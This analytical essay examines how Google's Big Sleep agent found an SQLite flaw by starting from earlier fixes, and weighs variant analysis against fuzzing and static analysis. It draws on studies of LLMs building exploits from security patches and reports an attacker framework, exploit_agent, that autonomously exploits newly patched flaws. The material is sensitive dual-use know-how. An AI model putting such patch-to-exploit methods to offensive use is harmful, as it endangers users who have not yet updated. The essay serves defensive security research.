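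This is a weakness of fuzzers that rely on coverage, but the test is not strong evidence against fuzzing in general. The test was fairly small: 150 CPU-hours is about six days on one processor core, or less than two and a half hours on a 64-core machine. AFL is also badly suited to SQL, as the team acknowledges, because most of its random changes produce invalid queries that the parser rejects. A fuzzer that builds valid SQL from a list of tables and columns would avoid this problem and could easily combine `generate_series` with a condition on the rowid. The team thought a target-specific fuzzer would probably be "at least as effective" at finding vulnerabilities.

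The team also suggested that AFL had reached a "natural saturation point" on SQLite, where it had been very effective in 2015. That may be true of SQLite's older code, but it does not explain why AFL missed this flaw, which had existed for only about seven weeks.

### What the team did not publish

Google Project Zero published one success and very little about the rest of the experiment. It did not report how many commits it tried, how many trajectories it ran for each, or how many of them found nothing. Finding one flaw in 20 runs would be much more impressive than finding one in 20,000, particularly if the agent reached the faulty case by trying conditions at random. The team also did not report any runs without a seed commit, so readers cannot tell how much the seed helped.

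The number of false or unimportant reports is also missing. The automatic check would have rejected claims without a crash, but it could have let through assertion failures with no security consequences, which the researchers would have had to examine by hand. Software maintainers face similar work when other people send them their tools' findings. According to SQLite's *About This Forum*, since 17 May 2026 anyone reporting a bug found by an AI agent, a fuzzer or a similar tool has had to use a separate forum.

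The team did not report how much money or computing time the agent's runs took. AFL ran for 150 CPU-hours and found nothing, but without comparable figures for the agent, readers cannot tell which method used fewer resources.

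## The argument for starting a model from an earlier fix

The post in which Google Project Zero announced the SQLite find explains in two short paragraphs why the team chose variant analysis. The argument has four premises:

1. Attackers keep exploiting variants of flaws that vendors have already patched.
2. Fuzzing is not catching those variants.
3. Looking for variants by hand is a cost-effective method for attackers.
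4. A known bug removes much of the ambiguity from the search, so variant analysis suits "current LLMs" (large language models) better than open-ended vulnerability research.

The team treats the claims about fuzzing and cost as consequences of the continuing attacks. These three premises explain why variants are worth finding. Only the fourth premise concerns language models, and the team introduced it with the words "We also feel".

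### Whether attackers were still using variants in 2024

In 2022, 41% of exploited zero-days were variants. No later figure had been published by late 2024, so nobody outside Google could check whether the trend was continuing.

This gap barely weakens the argument, which requires only that attackers keep exploiting variants, not that variants make up a rising share of zero-days. Charrier and colleagues counted 78 zero-days exploited in 2024. If the share of variants had halved to about 20%, there would still have been about 16 that year, close to the 17 that Google originally counted for 2022. The premise is therefore probably true whether or not there was a trend.

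The counts give much less support to the theory that the team wanted its agent to start from: "This was a previous bug; there is probably another similar one somewhere". Project Zero started with exploited flaws and counted how many were related to an earlier one. That share can be very different from the odds that an agent starting with a fix will find a related flaw.

If vendors fix 5,000 vulnerabilities in a year and 17 of those fixes leave a variant that attackers exploit, variants could make up 41% of exploited zero-days even though only about one fix in 300 left an exploited variant. The chance that a fix leaves any variant must be higher, since attackers don't exploit every variant. But nobody has published that rate, which determines how much of an agent's effort goes into fixes with no variant to find.

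The number of fixes a model could start from is also growing quickly. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Chrome versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined.

### What the exploited variants say about fuzzing

Project Zero's records include only the variants that fuzzers and every other defence failed to remove in time. If fuzzers had removed 90 out of 100 variants and attackers had used the other ten, the records would contain only those ten. They would look the same if only ten variants had existed and fuzzers had caught none. The records therefore show that fuzzing misses some variants, which is a much weaker claim than that it "is not succeeding".

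Better evidence comes from individual bugs that fuzzers are badly suited to finding. The SQLite flaw, which AFL missed, is one. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues describe another, which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found in CGIF, a library for GIF images. CGIF sized its buffer on the assumption that compressed data would always be smaller than the original. The compression method, LZW, builds a table of sequences that have already appeared and adds a "clear" code to the output when the table is full. An image that fills the table can make the compressed data larger than the original and overflow the buffer. According to Carlini and colleagues, tests could run every line and every branch of CGIF without exposing this flaw.

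But the account does not present the CGIF flaw as a variant of anything. The flaw illustrates a general weakness of fuzzers that rely on code coverage, and there is no obvious reason this weakness would affect variants more than other bugs. A variant should often be easier for a fuzzer to find, because the earlier bug supplies a sample input. For example, the two Windows printing flaws from 2019 and 2020 differed only in the message type. A fuzzer that started from the earlier exploit's message would have had to change only one value, a kind of change fuzzers make routinely, though someone would first have had to build a harness for that Windows process.

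Fuzzing and variant analysis therefore complement each other. Stone's definition of variant analysis includes improving a fuzzer that missed the original bug. Language models can help with this too, and Chrome's security team began using them in 2023 to make its fuzzers reach more code. Google still considers fuzzing especially effective for bugs that depend on distant parts of the code or on a combination of seemingly unrelated operations.

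### Searching the code for a pattern

Static analysis, a third option, examines source code without running it, so it needs neither a harness nor an input that reaches the flaw. It would have suited the search of Linux kernel files that Project Zero's researchers did by hand.

Man Yue Mo of Semmle, a company that made tools for querying source code, reported the Chrome audio flaw CVE-2019-13695 seven months before the reported exploitation of a nearly identical one, CVE-2020-6572. Defenders knew the pattern well before they learned of the attack. The case is suggestive, but Semmle's business does not prove that a query found the first flaw or would have found the second.

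A query could also have found the SQLite flaw by listing the functions that turn the column number into an array index without first ruling out negative numbers. It would have to ignore assertions, since release builds leave them out. Once written, the query takes almost no effort to run on each new version.

However, a query finds only what its author described. In 2025 attackers escaped Chrome's sandbox on Windows through CVE-2025-2783, which Charrier and colleagues trace to a failure to validate special handles with the value −2. This resembles the SQLite mistake, because both programs mishandled a negative number with a reserved meaning, but a query written for SQLite's column numbers would never find it. A language model might be able to apply the idea from one program to the other, which would be an advantage over static rules.

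Models can also do the pattern search themselves. On OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, Claude first tried fuzzing and then manual analysis, without success. It then searched the code for functions that programmers often misuse, and found several calls in a row to `strcat`, which joins pieces of text without checking that the result fits. One of these was a buffer overflow. Any text search can list the uses of `strcat`, but Claude also worked out which of them mattered. According to Carlini and colleagues, ordinary fuzzers had rarely reached the vulnerable line because so many conditions had to hold first.

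### What a published fix is worth to attackers

Attackers do not publish their costs, so the evidence that manual variant analysis is cost-effective for them is indirect. The most instructive case in Stone's review of 2021 is CVE-2021-30869, a flaw in the messages that programs on Apple devices exchange through the kernel, the core of the operating system. It was a close variant of CVE-2020-27932, which attackers had exploited in 2020.

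Tielei Wang and Xinru Chi found the new flaw in December 2020, while doing variant analysis on the old one. Wang noticed that Apple had fixed it in test versions of iOS 14.4 and macOS 11.2, so the two presented it at a security conference in April 2021. Attackers used the flaw against macOS 10 with the same exploitation technique as in the presentation.

The case is good evidence that two skilled people could find a valuable variant fairly quickly, but weaker evidence about what attackers do. The attackers used a matching technique, so they may have learned it from the conference, in which case the researchers had done the variant analysis for them. They may equally have found the flaw on their own, and there isn't enough public information to tell which happened.

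Fixes in one product can also point to flaws in another. In 2021, attackers exploited a flaw in a Safari feature that stores data for web pages. Stone described it as "very, very similar" to one that Chrome's developers had fixed in January 2020. Anyone reading Chrome's public code could have checked whether Safari had the same problem.

More recent evidence concerns n-day exploits, not new variants. An attacker can compare the code before and after a fix to work out what the flaw was, and then exploit that same flaw.

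*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could turn security fixes into exploits. Each model received the public diffs for 18 security fixes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with the developers' tests removed, and versions of the engine from before and after each fix. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, produced a working crash for 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes. It turned eight of them into exploits that ran the attacker's code. Claude Opus 4.5 had produced crashes for only two. The typical fix in the study had been public for 19 days before Firefox users received it.

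The researchers also tested the models on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, without source code. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 and gained full control with eight, at an average cost of about $2,000 per working exploit.

These results don't directly measure how well models find variants, because the scoring excluded them. An input counted only if it crashed the old version and not the fixed one. If a model had noticed that a fix was incomplete and found another way to trigger the same mistake, its input would have crashed both versions and the researchers would have scored it as a failure. This rule made sense for the study's purpose, but it discarded the inputs that would be most useful to someone looking for variants.

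Attackers no longer need a restricted model for this kind of work. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, could build attacks on Firefox from published fixes before users had the update. This took $1,000 worth of computing.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group has since found a real attacker doing much the same. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, summarizes the group's November report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. An exposed server held a framework called exploit_agent, which continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identified a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it with no human involved. The server also held data taken from victims.

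The group believes attackers may find it more efficient to use models to exploit patched flaws than to search for zero-days, because the material to study is finite. This weakens the case that attackers will turn to variant analysis. If a model can build an n-day exploit for $2,000, an attacker whose targets are slow to update has little reason to pay for a search for new flaws.

Variants remain useful against targets that update promptly, which are often the most valuable targets. Variants may also become more valuable as vendors deliver fixes faster. Google is testing two Chrome security releases a week, which leaves attackers less time to use each n-day. An attacker who already has a model reading every fix could have it look for similar mistakes with little extra effort, although the reports on exploit_agent describe only attacks on the patched flaws.

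### Whether a known bug makes the search easier

In an open-ended search, a researcher has to decide where to look, what kind of mistake to look for and when to give up. An earlier fix suggests where to look and what to look for, which is a plausible reason to expect a model to do better with one. The best single example comes from Anthropic.

In February 2026 Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of open-source projects and some standard tools, with no instructions on how to use them. One project was Ghostscript, which processes PostScript and PDF files. Claude first tried fuzzing and then analysing the code, but found nothing significant. It then read the commit history, found a commit that fixed a security problem, and worked out what had changed. It looked for other places that called the same function, found one without the fix, and built a file that crashed Ghostscript.

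Unlike the 2024 SQLite find, this was variant analysis in the strict sense, because Claude started from a security fix and found the same mistake elsewhere. Claude also chose the method itself. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) lists the methods in the same order but places the search for similar bugs after the discovery. In the researchers' account, Claude made the discovery through that search.

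In the Ghostscript case, the same model also failed on the program without a past fix and succeeded with one. This is close to a comparison but not a controlled one, because Claude may have learned things from the failed attempts that helped later. The researchers also picked Ghostscript as one of three cases to describe from more than 500 high-severity flaws they had validated, and it was the only one of the three that involved a past fix. The OpenSC discovery started from a list of risky functions, and the CGIF discovery from an understanding of LZW.

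The OpenSC example suggests that any good way of narrowing the search may help, even one that doesn't involve an earlier bug. Even a rumour may be enough. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose agents started with only a rough idea of the flaw and found an exploit before the public patch was available.

Google's work on Chrome in 2026 is the strongest evidence that models can also find vulnerabilities without an earlier fix as a clue. Early in the year, the Chrome team built an agent system that used Gemini to search the wider Chrome code base. It found a flaw that was more than 13 years old. An attacker who had already taken over the part of Chrome that displays web pages could use the flaw to make the rest of the browser read files on the user's computer.

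Google says it added a knowledge base of Chrome's past CVEs and entire Git history after this find. The agent seems to have found the old flaw without that information, though Google does not describe its exact instructions. Developers also reduced ambiguity by writing files that explain which parts of Chrome should trust which others, and a separate "critic" agent used those files when reviewing the results. The team also ran the models over the same code several times, because a model can miss a flaw on one run and find it on the next.

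Firefox is a second example of broad success. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025.

None of this refutes what Google Project Zero wrote in 2024, which compared two tasks for the models of the time. Open-ended search may have been nearly hopeless for Gemini 1.5 Pro but only more expensive than starting from an earlier fix for its successors. It is now hard to argue that a model needs an earlier bug to get started. Google added the old CVEs anyway, which suggests that its engineers still expect them to help. Measuring how much they help would require running the same model on the same code with the same budget, once with past fixes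 and once without, and counting the confirmed flaws.

A search based only on past fixes would also have missed most of the exploited zero-days that Google originally counted for 2022, even if it had found every variant.

### What Big Sleep has started from since 2024

In July 2025 Google announced Big Sleep's best-known later find, CVE-2025-6965, another flaw in SQLite. Walker (2025) writes in *A summer of security* that the discovery was "based on intel from Google Threat Intelligence" and that only attackers had known of the flaw. As far as Google has disclosed, the agent did not start from a past fix.

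In The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a Google spokesperson said the company's threat intelligence group had found traces of attackers preparing a zero-day but could not tell which vulnerability they meant to use. The group passed these limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Google declined to describe the clues or name the attackers, so outsiders cannot judge how much the clues had narrowed the search.

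Joyce (2025) adds in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person doing Big Sleep's job would have had to go through two versions of the source code to find the vulnerability. The agent may therefore have compared versions, as it might in variant analysis, but Joyce does not mention an earlier vulnerability. The flaw was an integer overflow that could make SQLite read past the end of an array. It affected every version before 3.50.2 (The Hacker News, 2025), so unlike the flaw from 2024, it had reached users.

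For most of Big Sleep's other finds, public accounts give the result but not the starting point of the search. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* lists the video software FFmpeg and the image software ImageMagick among the affected projects. Paganini (2025), in *Google fixed Chrome flaw found by Big Sleep AI*, reports an out-of-bounds write in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. BTW Media reports that Apple credited Big Sleep in the notes for its November 2025 Safari release. Any of these finds could have come from variant analysis, but they can't count as evidence for it.

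By mid-2026, Big Sleep and CodeMender, a related Google tool, were checking all Chrome code changes for security bugs every 24 hours. Google credits the two tools with keeping more than 20 vulnerabilities, one of them critical, out of finished releases in May, but does not say how many each tool caught.

This routine is closer to what the agent did in the 2024 experiment than to Stone's idea of variant analysis. It starts from a recent change of any kind and checks whether that change has made something unsafe. Google explains that scanning the whole code base cannot keep up with Chrome's development, and that a small change in one place can make safe code elsewhere vulnerable. A daily check of code changes might have caught WebKit's "zombie" flaw in 2016, when the clean-up commits reintroduced it.
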